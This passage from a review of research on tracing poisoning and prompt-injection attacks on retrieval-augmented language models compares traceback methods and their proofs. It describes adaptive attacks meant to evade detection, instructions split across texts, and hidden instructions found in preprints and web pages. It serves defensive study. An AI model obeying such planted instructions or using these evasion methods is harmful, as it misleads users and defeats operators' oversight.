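Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks in their main tests, then three adaptive ones and three they call advanced. They never list the advanced attacks together, but counting the last three rows of the table gives a total of 15.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Among AttnTrace's 15? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Plants false passages | Yes |
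| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Plants false passages fitted to the retriever | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Plants an instruction to give a wrong answer | Partly, in long documents |
| HijackRAG | Plants texts that lead to a chosen wrong answer | No |
| LIAR | Plants texts fitted to both the retriever and a language model | No |
| Jamming | Plants texts that cause a refusal | Yes |
| BadRAG | Plants texts fitted to the retriever, here to cause a refusal | No |
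| Phantom | The same aim, with another method | No |
| AgentPoison | The same aim, with another method | Partly, in an agent's memory |
| Benign text perturbation (adaptive) | Adds harmless text on the same question to each planted text | No |
| Poisoned text perturbation (adaptive) | Adds text planted for another question | No |
| Adversarial perturbation (adaptive) | Adds a string meant to lower two of RAGOrigin's scores | No |
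| Multihop attack | Plants two texts that work only together | No, but the paper tests a similar pair |
| Adaptive prompt injection | Plants an instruction aimed at RAGOrigin's own prompt | No |
| Text removal | Deletes correct texts from the database | No |

Only three attacks appear in both sets in much the same form, so the overlap is smaller than the two totals of 15 suggest. Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison also have the same target output in these tests, a fixed refusal sentence. The AgentPoison row therefore provides no evidence about harmful actions by an agent, and the Phantom row provides none about hostile opinions.

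Phantom worked for 92% to 100% of questions in the RAGOrigin tests, although it had failed on every original dataset in the benchmark by several of the same researchers. This is probably because each attack in the RAGOrigin tests plants five texts per target question, whereas the original Phantom relies on one document activated by a trigger.

The main tests used five question sets (NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, BoolQ and SQuAD), with 100 successful attacks for each combination. RAGOrigin had a false negative rate that rounded to zero in all 45 combinations, and it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts. After the researchers removed the texts it identified, at most 1% of the attacks still worked.

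They also retested RAGForensics. It missed at most 7% of the planted texts in attacks that aimed at a wrong answer, but it missed most of the planted texts that caused refusals. The next table shows the share it missed.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | BoolQ | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jamming | 61% | 84% | 52% | 36% | 82% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 77% | 81% | 88% | 82% |
| Phantom | 79% | 87% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
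| AgentPoison | 80% | 54% | 83% | 85% | 46% |

Zhang and colleagues think the instructions in the planted texts cause the judging model's errors. But RAGForensics caught nearly all the prompt injections, which also contain instructions, so the refusal itself may be the bigger problem. In the one example they print, the model matched the text to the reply but classified the reply as an ordinary disclaimer, as a user might, and the text as harmless. RAGOrigin avoids this mistake because it measures how much a text raises the probability of the refusal, regardless of what the refusal means.

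Two general methods for attributing answers to context did worse than RAGOrigin on every attack. ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of the planted texts on NQ, and AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out, missed 33% to 52%. Both also flagged about a quarter or more of the harmless texts.

### Bigger databases, rival attackers and imperfect reports

The next table gives RAGOrigin's worst error rates when Zhang and colleagues changed one condition at a time. All the tests use NQ questions except the one on ELI5, a set of questions that require long explanations. The tests with reworded, partly correct, or rival answers leave out the four refusal attacks.

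| Condition | Harmless texts flagged, at most | Planted texts missed, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of 16.7 million texts | 2% | 1% |
| ELI5 questions | 1% | 0% |
| Between 5 and 50 planted texts per question | 1% | 3% |
| Several attack methods used on one question | 1% | 0% |
| Several attackers with different target questions | 2% | 0% |
| Several attackers with different answers to one question | 3% | 0% |
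| User's question differs in wording from the attacker's | 3% | 2% |
| User reports the wrong answer in other words | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong answer also contains correct facts | 4% | 2% |
| Ten relevant texts per question added before the traceback | 3% | 0% |

The researchers built the largest database, with 16.7 million texts, by merging the databases of NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Size made little difference, as one would expect from the design, because only the retriever has to search all the texts, which it already does for every question. The later steps work on at most a few dozen texts.

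A RAGOrigin traceback on the five main datasets took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with about 1.3 seconds for the RAG system to answer a question. The fees for GPT-4o-mini came to at most $0.0004.

The ELI5 result partly addresses the complaint that these experiments use only short factual questions, but each attack still had a definite target answer. Neither method can trace untargeted attacks, in which planted texts cause various wrong answers instead of one chosen by the attacker. RAGOrigin also handles only single questions, not conversations in which the answer depends on earlier turns.

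The tests of imperfect reports cover only small mistakes, in which another language model reworded the wrong answer but kept its meaning. They don't show what happens when a user misremembers what the system claimed.

False reports are a bigger threat, because an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong and RAGOrigin would search for the texts that support it. None of its three scores measures whether a text is true, so it might well flag the best sources in the database. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person check the flagged texts before deleting them.

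The changing database is also an easy case, because the researchers only added texts. In a real attack, someone might delete or rewrite the planted text after it had affected an answer. The operator would then need an older copy of the database to find it.

### Wrong answers without an attack

Both methods need a way to exclude mistakes a model makes on its own. RAGOrigin needs it more because its clustering always flags at least one text, even if nobody has planted any.

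Zhang and colleagues ask the language model the same question without any retrieved texts. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. They collected 100 wrong answers from each dataset with no attack present, and the check correctly ruled out an attack for 97% of them.

The 97% does not measure how often the check would dismiss a real attack. An attacker might choose a common misconception as the target answer, and the model might repeat it even without the planted texts. The operator would then dismiss the attack and leave those texts in place. The check could also mistake an honest but outdated document for an attack. The model would probably not give the outdated answer without that document, so RAGOrigin would treat it as an attack. The operator may want to correct the document, but should not accuse its author.

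As its last step, RAGForensics removes the texts it has flagged and asks the system the same question again. If the wrong answer persists, the method classifies it as an innocent error rather than the result of an attack. This check works only if the method has found the planted texts, and the paper gives no error rate for it. In the retest by Zhang and colleagues, between 55% and 97% of the refusals persisted after RAGForensics had removed everything it flagged, so its rule would classify all of those attacks as innocent errors.

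### RAGForensics and RAGOrigin beside AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues compared both methods with AttnTrace in their standard tests, which used five planted instructions or texts and Llama-3.1-8B as the attacked model. On NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, precision and recall are equal.

| Dataset | RAGForensics, precision / recall | Seconds | RAGOrigin, precision / recall | Seconds | AttnTrace, precision / recall | Seconds |
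| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 0.53 / 0.42 | 372 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 9 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.47 / 0.40 | 448 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 14 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 44 |
| QMSum | 0.60 / 0.47 | 323 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 10 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 19 |
| NQ | 0.99 / 0.99 | 170 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 4 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 0.98 / 0.98 | 172 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 4 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.90 / 0.90 | 173 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 4 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 6 |

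RAGOrigin usually took half of AttnTrace's time or less, with no loss of accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it located instructions in long documents as well as AttnTrace did. This somewhat contradicts their description, elsewhere in the paper, of RAGOrigin as tailored to RAG and not applicable to general long-context uses.

The planted instructions name the question they are meant to affect, so they score highly on both of RAGOrigin's measures of relevance to the question, which may help RAGOrigin trace them. It would lack that advantage against a hidden instruction that applies to any request, such as one to praise a document. AttnTrace does not use relevance to the question. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review an online paper that contained a hidden instruction of this kind, and AttnTrace ranked the right passage first in a text of more than 18,000 words. This was a single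 case, and they did not run RAGOrigin on it.

RAGForensics performed as well as the other methods on NQ and HotpotQA but found fewer than half of the malicious passages in long documents. Its designers had reported that it missed at most 1.2% of planted instructions in RAG databases. Each instruction in their tests was a separate text, whereas in this experiment the instructions were inside 100-word passages about something else, and some passages contained only part of an instruction. This may be why the judge missed so many, though neither paper tests this explanation.

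Reported running times also differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues found that RAGForensics took about as long as RAGOrigin, roughly two seconds, but in the AttnTrace comparison it took nearly three minutes or more. The longer times would fit a judge that assesses the texts in the context one at a time, taking about three seconds for each. Running those judgements in parallel could presumably save most of that time.

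This comparison tests how well the methods score texts the model has already seen, not how well they search a database. MemAudit searches beyond a single context, but its experiments use a different attack, so its results aren't comparable either. The standard tests also suit RAGForensics and RAGOrigin because both methods judge each text separately, and in these tests every planted text can produce the wrong answer on its own. Wang and colleagues found that both methods did much worse when an attacker split one instruction across several texts.

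## Mathematical guarantees and tests beyond their assumptions

In most traceback tests, each planted text can produce the wrong answer on its own. A real attacker might plant texts that work only in combination, or write them to mislead the traceback method. Nobody can test every such attack, so a proof that covered them all would be valuable. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds the responsible texts in two idealised cases, and the AttnTrace paper gives a mathematical result about attention weights. Both results depend on conditions that real attacks can easily break.

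### A guarantee for two ideal cases

The TracLLM proof treats the texts in a context as players in a game, as Shapley value theory does. Let $f(\mathcal{U})$ be the model's output when its context contains only the texts in $\mathcal{U}$, and let $O$ be the bad output. The proof assumes that some set of texts $\mathcal{T}^*$ is responsible for $O$ in one of two ways.

In a unanimity game, the model gives the output only if all the responsible texts are present:

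$$f(\mathcal{U}) = O \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathcal{T}^* \subseteq \mathcal{U}$$

The question about Alice and Charlie's heights is an example, since the model needs both comparisons with Bob. In an existence game, any one of the responsible texts is enough:

$$f(\mathcal{U}) = O \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathcal{T}^* \cap \mathcal{U} \neq \emptyset$$

Several copies of the same malicious instruction would fit this definition if each copy worked on its own and nothing else in the context produced the same answer.

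Wang and colleagues prove that in either game, TracLLM returns every text in $\mathcal{T}^*$ if it uses Shapley values and returns at least as many texts as $\mathcal{T}^*$ contains.

The calculation is easy to follow with two responsible texts, $A$ and $B$. Give a context the value 1 if the model outputs $O$ and 0 if it doesn't. There are two orders in which to add the texts. In the unanimity game, the value rises from 0 to 1 when the second text arrives, so $B$ gets the credit in the order $A, B$ and $A$ gets it in the order $B, A$. In the existence game, the first text to arrive gets the credit. Either way, each text gets a credit of 1 in one order and 0 in the other:

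$$\phi(A) = \phi(B) = \frac{0 + 1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

TracLLM scores groups of texts before it scores single ones, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose $g$ of the groups contain at least one responsible text. In every order of adding the groups, exactly one of these $g$ groups gets all the credit (the last one added in a unanimity game, the first in an existence game). By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of $1/g$. All other groups score zero because adding them never changes the output.

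The number of groups with a positive score can't exceed the number of responsible texts. If the search keeps at least that many groups, it keeps every group with a positive score. It then splits each kept group in half, and the same argument applies in each round until every group is a single text.

### Where real attacks leave the two cases

The proof requires exact Shapley values. With ten groups, that means running the model on all 1,024 combinations in each round. Wang and colleagues instead used 20 random orders, which take about 200 runs. A random sample can miss a group that matters. If an answer needs five texts, each in a different group, only the last of those groups to be added gets credit in each order. Each group then has a $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, chance of getting no credit in a given round. With five orders, the number used for ordinary Shapley values on long documents, the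 chance would be 33%.

The guarantee also requires the value to be a strict yes or no. In the experiments on open models, TracLLM instead used the probability of the output, which almost any text can change slightly. Irrelevant texts therefore no longer score exactly zero, and noise can raise one of them above a text that matters.

The main prompt injection test violates another of the proposition's conditions, that TracLLM return at least as many texts as are responsible for the output. The five planted instructions spanned about six passages, but TracLLM returned only five. Its result was still close to the best possible with five passages, though the proposition does not guarantee this.

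The most restrictive condition is that the output must fit one of the two games. Suppose one text states that Bob is taller than Charlie and two others state that Alice is taller than Bob. Concluding that Alice is taller than Charlie requires the first text and either of the other two, so this case is a mixture of the two games. The exact Shapley values are 2/3 for the first text and 1/6 for each duplicate, so scoring the texts one by one would find all three.

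TracLLM's search can still miss one of the duplicates. If the text about Charlie is in the same group as one duplicate, that group produces the answer by itself. The group with the other duplicate then adds nothing to any combination and scores zero, so the search may discard it. Once the text about Charlie is removed, the remaining duplicate can't produce this answer, but an operator who wanted to find everything the attacker planted would have missed it.

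Both definitions also require that clean texts make no difference to the result. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the attack succeeded more often as planted texts replaced clean ones, so the result for many questions depended on the balance between the two, and neither definition covers these cases. The definitions also exclude questions for which the model gives the target answer even without an attack, as it sometimes did on HotpotQA.

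Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker will find it hard to write effective texts that also evade TracLLM. This is right within the two games, and the general idea is plausible, since a text with a strong effect on the output should be easier to find by measuring effects. But the proposition does not show that evasion gets harder as a text becomes more effective, because in these games a set of texts either produces the output or doesn't. The paper's discussion of adaptive attacks relies on the proposition and on the results for 13 known attacks, and includes no attack designed to evade TracLLM.

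### A limit on attention weights

AttnTrace has no comparable guarantee. The result in its paper concerns how texts promoting the same answer divide the model's attention between them, a problem the method tries to fix.

In each attention head, the model computes a key vector $h_j$ for every token in the context and a query vector $q$ for the token it is about to produce. If the vectors have $d$ entries and the context has $n$ tokens, the attention weight of token $j$ is

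$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\big(q \cdot h_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\big(q \cdot h_i / \sqrt{d}\big)}$$

The weights add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the rest.

Suppose that $m$ of these tokens can lead the model to the bad output, and let $\alpha_{\max}$ be the largest weight on any of them. Let $\lambda$ measure how much their key vectors differ (it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, or the variance in the direction where they vary most). Wang and colleagues prove that

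$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-c\sqrt{m}}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad c = \|q\|\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{d}}$$

The proof starts by leaving the other tokens out of the sum, which can only make the remaining weights larger. It then uses $\lambda$ to bound the differences between the scores of the $m$ tokens. If the scores are close together, no single token can receive most of the attention.

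When all $m$ key vectors are identical, $\lambda$ and $c$ are zero and the limit is $1/m$, so ten such tokens can get at most 0.1 each. When the vectors differ, the limit can behave differently, as the next table shows for three values of $c$.

| Number of tokens, $m$ | Limit with $c = 0$ | Limit with $c = 0.1$ | Limit with $c = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
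| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

With $c = 1$, the limit falls slightly and then rises towards 1 as $m$ increases, because the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than $m$ grows. A limit of 1 excludes nothing, so the result supports the divided-attention explanation only when the tokens' key vectors are very similar.

Wang and colleagues present the analysis as an insight into a simplified setting, and they checked whether the vectors are similar. For one HotpotQA question with ten planted texts, they plotted the key vectors of each text's final tokens in the model's fifth layer, and the planted texts' vectors formed a cluster. One question is not much evidence, and a visible cluster doesn't show that $c$ is small enough for the limit to fall. Their direct measurements are more convincing, because the highest attention weight on a planted token fell as they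 added planted texts.

Even a low limit would not show that AttnTrace finds the right texts, because the limit applies to planted tokens, and traceback also requires clean texts to score lower than planted ones. The limit does give a reason to test smaller subsets of the context, where fewer planted texts compete. But this reasoning applies to texts that duplicate one another. If an attack depends on several different texts, using subsets could be a disadvantage because it would often separate them.

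### Texts that work only together

One experiment in the TracLLM paper comes close to testing the two games directly. Wang and colleagues hid harmless statements in a long text and asked a question about them. In one version, they inserted the same statement three times, so any one copy was enough to answer the question. In the other, they inserted three different statements, each with part of the answer. TracLLM found 96% of the relevant passages in both versions. Removing the passages it flagged reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to zero in the first version and from 73% to zero in the second.

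Wang and colleagues also planted malicious texts in pairs, one containing the wrong answer and the other directing the model to it. They used GPT-4o-mini because Llama-3.1-8B can't reliably do the reasoning needed to connect the two texts. The attack succeeded on 65% of MuSiQue queries as prompt injection and on 75% of NQ queries as knowledge corruption.

| Attack | Recall, single-text contribution | Recall, TracLLM | Precision, single-text contribution | Precision, TracLLM |
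| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge corruption | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

TracLLM's precision is low mostly because it flags five texts when the attacker planted two, which limits precision on NQ to at most 0.40. Single-text contribution, which had matched TracLLM on ordinary prompt injections, missed most of the planted texts. Its recall of 0.36 on NQ is still well above the 0.10 expected from guessing, perhaps because the text containing the wrong answer sometimes had an effect on its own. If so, the pairs were not a pure unanimity game either.

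AttnTrace did at least as well in a later test of the same attacks, with a recall of 0.98 for prompt injection and 0.99 for knowledge corruption. It took 21 seconds per answer for prompt injection and 9 for knowledge corruption, while TracLLM took 389 and 150.

This result is a little surprising because each of AttnTrace's 30 subsets contains only 40% of the texts, so both members of a pair appear together in only about five subsets. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that each output token draws on all the tokens before it, so attention captures the combined influence of several texts. Another likely reason is that AttnTrace supplies the bad answer together with each subset and measures which texts the answer's tokens attend to, without testing whether the subset would produce that answer. A text that contains the words of the answer can therefore score highly even when its partner is missing.

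A harder test in the AttnTrace paper splits one instruction across four texts placed at random in a long document. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 100 of these attacks, and GPT-4o-mini was the target. Because current models mostly resisted the attack, Wang and colleagues removed the user's own instruction from the prompt. The results therefore measure how well the methods trace such an attack once it has worked, not how often it would work in a normal application.

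The table gives recall with five passages flagged.

| Dataset | AttnTrace | RAGOrigin | RAGForensics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| QMSum | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

AttnTrace found most of the pieces, and flagging ten passages raised its recall to between 0.88 and 0.98. RAGForensics found almost none. It uses a language model to judge whether each text, on its own, is meant to lead to the wrong answer, and a fragment of an instruction usually doesn't look like an attempt to do so.

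Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to judging texts separately. That is probably only part of the explanation for RAGOrigin. Two of its three scores measure how closely a text matches the user's question, and the fragments in this test are unrelated to any question. A complete instruction that was equally unrelated might also have scored poorly.

By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on pairs of planted texts that work only together, it missed at most 2% of the planted texts across five datasets and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless ones. The planted texts were in a RAG database, so each had to resemble the question for the retriever to select it. Judging texts one at a time can therefore work against a combined attack if each part is recognisably about the question, but it doesn't help with fragments hidden in a document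 the user has already supplied.

The comparison on four-part instructions omits TracLLM, even though TracLLM's proof covers outputs that need several texts at once. Testing it on these instructions would be informative because four necessary texts are harder for its sampling to handle than two. If the four texts are in different groups, each random order credits only one of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that if an attacker controlled every text in the context, AttnTrace could rank the texts by importance, which might help an investigator understand the attack. They did not test this, and precision and recall would mean little because there would be no clean texts to distinguish from malicious ones.

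### Attackers who know the traceback method

The attacks described so far were not designed to counter traceback. In an adaptive test, researchers assume that the attacker knows which traceback method the investigator will use and tries to mislead that method. The next table compares the share of malicious texts that each of four methods found with and without such an attempt. The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

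| Method | Tests | Found, ordinary attack | Found, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's own citations | NQ | 88% | 50% |
| AttnTrace | NQ, short contexts | 100% | 100% |
| RAGForensics | NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO | At least 96.8% | At least 95.3% |
| RAGOrigin | NQ | 100% | 100% |

Asking a model to cite its sources was the only approach that clearly failed. A model that an attacker has already misled is unreliable at identifying what misled it. Under prompt injection, the share of malicious passages that GPT-4o cited fell from 60% to 36% on MuSiQue, from 54% to 33% on NarrativeQA and from 66% to 40% on QMSum. This is strong evidence of a weakness, because the attack took little effort and the drop appeared on all six datasets.

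Wang and colleagues contrast this with TracLLM, which doesn't ask a model for its sources. However, the TracLLM scores they give are essentially the same as those from the ordinary tests, so they apparently did not rerun TracLLM on the altered texts. TracLLM would probably have held up better, but the comparison doesn't show that.

The adaptive attack on AttnTrace tried to produce texts that mislead the model while receiving little of its attention. Wang and colleagues tested it on 50 NQ queries, each with ten clean documents and one malicious text, and AttnTrace had to pick one text. Whenever the attack had worked, AttnTrace picked the malicious text, in every version they tried. After that text was removed, the wrong answer appeared for 2% of queries, the same rate as without an attack.

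They ran the experiment in two forms, and the success rates show how the attacker's two aims interact.

| What the attacker aimed for | Attack success, first form | Attack success, second form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special design | 90% | 80% |
| The wrong answer only | 100% | 98% |
| Low attention only | 28% | 62% |
| Both | 94% | 98% |

When the attacker aimed only for low attention, the attack became less effective, especially in the first form. The attack worked nearly every time when the attacker aimed for both low attention and control of the answer, but the malicious text still stood out. In Wang and colleagues' example, the attacker had difficulty pushing the text's attention below about three times the usual maximum for clean texts. This supports their view that a text can't easily control an answer without drawing the model's attention.

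The attacker had one advantage in this test. The investigator used attention from a single layer of the model, so the attacker had to reduce attention only in that layer. In other respects the test was easy for the investigator, who had 11 texts to choose from, compared with 50 in the standard RAG tests and more than 100 passages in the long documents. The attacker also tried to lower a text's average attention across all its tokens, while AttnTrace normally ranks texts by their five highest-scoring tokens. An attack designed to lower that score would be a stricter test.

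*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced two adaptive attacks against its own method, RAGForensics. One was meant to mislead the judging model about the purpose of a planted text, and the other to make the text look harmless. The paper combined each with three existing attacks on three datasets. Without a defence, these 18 combinations succeeded for 40% to 98% of queries. RAGForensics missed at most 2.3% of the planted texts under the first adaptive attack and 4.7% under the second. It wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the harmless texts.

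Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against three adaptive versions of each of their nine main attacks. On NQ, the share of planted texts it missed was zero to two decimal places in all 27 combinations, and it wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless texts. It also missed no planted texts on any of five datasets when a separate attack targeted the prompt it uses for its scores.

One of the three adaptive versions tried to lower two of RAGOrigin's scores but not the third, similarity to the question. Zhang and colleagues argue that lowering that score would undermine the attack, because the retriever also uses it and a text has no effect unless it is retrieved. This argument is a better reason for confidence than the perfect results, since it applies to any attack that depends on retrieval. But evasion may still be possible, because a text needs only enough similarity to be retrieved,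 and RAGOrigin combines that score with two others that an attacker can try to influence.

### How much the designers' own tests establish

A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that one attempt didn't work, and the result depends heavily on the attacker's effort and skill. In every experiment here except the test of citations, the people who designed the traceback method also designed the attack on it. Wang and colleagues attacked citations, which compete with their own method, and citations were the only one of the four methods in the table that clearly failed. A team that has spent months making a method work may not be the best at imagining how to break it, even when it acts in good faith.

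The samples are also small. When the attacker pursued both aims in the first form of the AttnTrace test, 47 of 50 attacks succeeded. AttnTrace found the malicious text in all 47, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% (95% confidence limit). For the texts designed only to attract little attention, 14 attacks succeeded, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 19%. These limits apply only to further attacks of the same kind, on similar questions and contexts, and not to attacks of a different design.

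The tests rule out some easy ways to evade these methods. An attacker who knows how RAGForensics works can't defeat it just by making a false passage look slightly more harmless, and directly trying to reduce the attention a text receives did not hide it from AttnTrace in a short context. But Jia, Shao and colleagues found that defences against prompt injection did less well under broader testing than their designers had reported, and the same may well happen with traceback.

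RAGForensics easily passed its designers' adaptive tests, all of which used attacks that aim at a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the method, later tested it on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Although these attacks were not adapted to RAGForensics, it missed most of the planted texts.

The adaptive attacks in the later study show the same division. On NQ, RAGForensics missed at most 13% of the planted texts when the attacker wanted a wrong answer, and between 20% and 71% when the attacker wanted a refusal. The attacker's target output affected the miss rate far more than any attempt to evade the method, but the original adaptive tests had not varied the target output.

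## Evidence from deployed systems

Traceback studies test systems that the researchers set up and attacked themselves. Evidence from products in public use is patchier. Some comes from researchers who probe a product and report a weakness, which shows that an attack is possible. The rest comes from texts that people planted for their own purposes. These texts show what outsiders want a model to do, but often not whether any model did it.

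### Instructions hidden in research papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 English-language preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI tools. The preprints' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Each instruction asked for a favorable review in one to three sentences, and white text or tiny type hid it from human readers.

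These are prompt injections, no more elaborate than the hand-written attacks in the traceback tests. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that a simple search finds many more examples. Many authors seem to have copied the wording from one another.

Nikkei found the instructions by looking for them, not by following up a suspicious review, so its report documents 17 attempts and no confirmed success. Such an instruction has an effect only if someone gives the paper to a language model, which many conferences forbid reviewers to do. Elsevier bans these tools in peer review, while Springer Nature allows them for parts of the process. Wang and colleagues point out in the AttnTrace paper that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, uses a language model to write a review of every submission. Hidden text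 in a paper sent there would reach a model even if every human reviewer followed the rules.

The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A KAIST professor called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A Waseda professor defended it as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. An instruction to praise the paper also benefits its authors, so that defence would be stronger if the text only exposed the use of AI, for instance by making the model include an odd word.

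### Weaknesses that researchers reported

Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, answers questions by searching a company's messages and uploaded documents, both public and private. According to a disclosure that Wang and colleagues cite, an attacker could steer the assistant's answers by posting malicious text in a public channel. This closely resembles the RAG attacks, with the chat history as the knowledge database and a message as the planted text.

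The disclosure is evidence of a weakness, not of an attack on a real victim. The same is true of the earlier demonstrations on Bing's chat assistant, Nvidia's ChatRTX and HuggingChat, in which the testers planted the text themselves. These demonstrations do answer the objection that finished products might have protections that laboratory set-ups lack, because several products did not have enough protection to stop the attacks. They provide little evidence of how often anyone has tried the same thing with malicious intent.

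### Traceback on a manipulated review and a pizza recipe

Wang and colleagues tried each of their methods once on real material. For AttnTrace, they used GPT-4o-mini's review of a paper that contained an invisible instruction. The PDF-to-text converter extracted the instruction along with the visible text, and the resulting review strongly recommended acceptance.

Wang and colleagues then cut the 18,350-word paper into roughly 184 passages of 100 words and used Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in model for the traceback. AttnTrace took 36.2 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. That passage praises the paper in the same terms as one of the instructions Nikkei quoted, so the test material is authentic, although Wang and colleagues requested the review themselves.

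This case is harder than the standard tests in one way, because the output was a whole review instead of a short phrase and most of the review's words did not appear in the hidden instruction. But the case study includes no review of the same paper with the instruction removed, so it does not show whether GPT-4o-mini would have recommended acceptance anyway. If it would have, AttnTrace found an instruction that agreed with the review but did not cause it. An editor who suspected a paper could also search it for white text in less than 36 seconds.

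In the other case, which involved no attacker, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, recommended glue on pizza because of a joke in a Reddit discussion. Wang and colleagues downloaded all 303 comments from that discussion and gave them to TracLLM along with Google's answer. Again using Llama-3.1-8B, they asked for the one comment most responsible for the answer, and TracLLM returned the joke.

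Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the context from the discussion, because only Google knows which texts its system retrieved. The real context may have included passages from several websites. It may also have included only a few of the 303 comments, which would make the search easier. Searching the comments for the word "glue" would probably have narrowed them to a handful.

Traceback identifies the text that caused an answer, but not why someone wrote it. In the pizza case, RAGOrigin's check for innocent errors would probably have treated the joke comment as an attack, because a model is unlikely to recommend glue without having read it.

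In both cases the researchers already knew which text they were looking for. Two successes on well-known examples show that the methods can work outside the benchmarks, but we can't estimate an error rate from them.

### How common planted instructions are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack to explain it. After checking the matches, they were left with 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

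The instructions came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, which averaged 42 each. Searches of two other services, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. These additions are useful for studying what people plant but not for estimating how common the instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched one of their phrases.

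The next table shows what the instructions were for. One instruction can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI program | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
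| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Most of the laboratory attacks aim to produce a specific false answer, and nothing in the table closely matches that. The nearest equivalent is promotion, which includes instructions to cite a page as the authoritative source or to review something favorably. It also includes 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, so hidden instructions in CVs, a standard example in the research literature, do occur in practice.

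Much of the rest looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages. Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions, and the most common targets were programs that collect data. Many of these texts are hard to call malicious. The Waseda professor's argument follows the same pattern, in which someone who objects to a machine reading a text puts a trap in it.

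The instructions found on the web, though, use techniques very similar to those in laboratory attacks. About 99% simply tell the model to do something other than its task, as the hand-written attacks do. They are also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all cases. The most common template, an order to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Filters that recognise a few dozen wordings would catch nearly all of these instructions, at least until people changed the wordings.

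Google searched Common Crawl too, and in April 2026 reported a similar mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI programs away. One site contained text meant to lure them to a page that never stops loading. A few pages contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work, and a few contained instructions meant to steal data. Google did not find a significant number of advanced attacks like those security researchers had published in 2025. The security company Forcepoint published its own examples from web pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

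The number of detections that Google classed as malicious in its scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its report gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents themselves.

### Where the instructions sit and how long they last

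Readers of a web page would rarely notice these texts. About 70% of the instructions in the study by Khodayari and colleagues are in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in a page's code or descriptions meant for search engines. More than half are in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends along with the page. Many of the others are on the page but hidden by a colour that matches the background, tiny type or an overlapping element.

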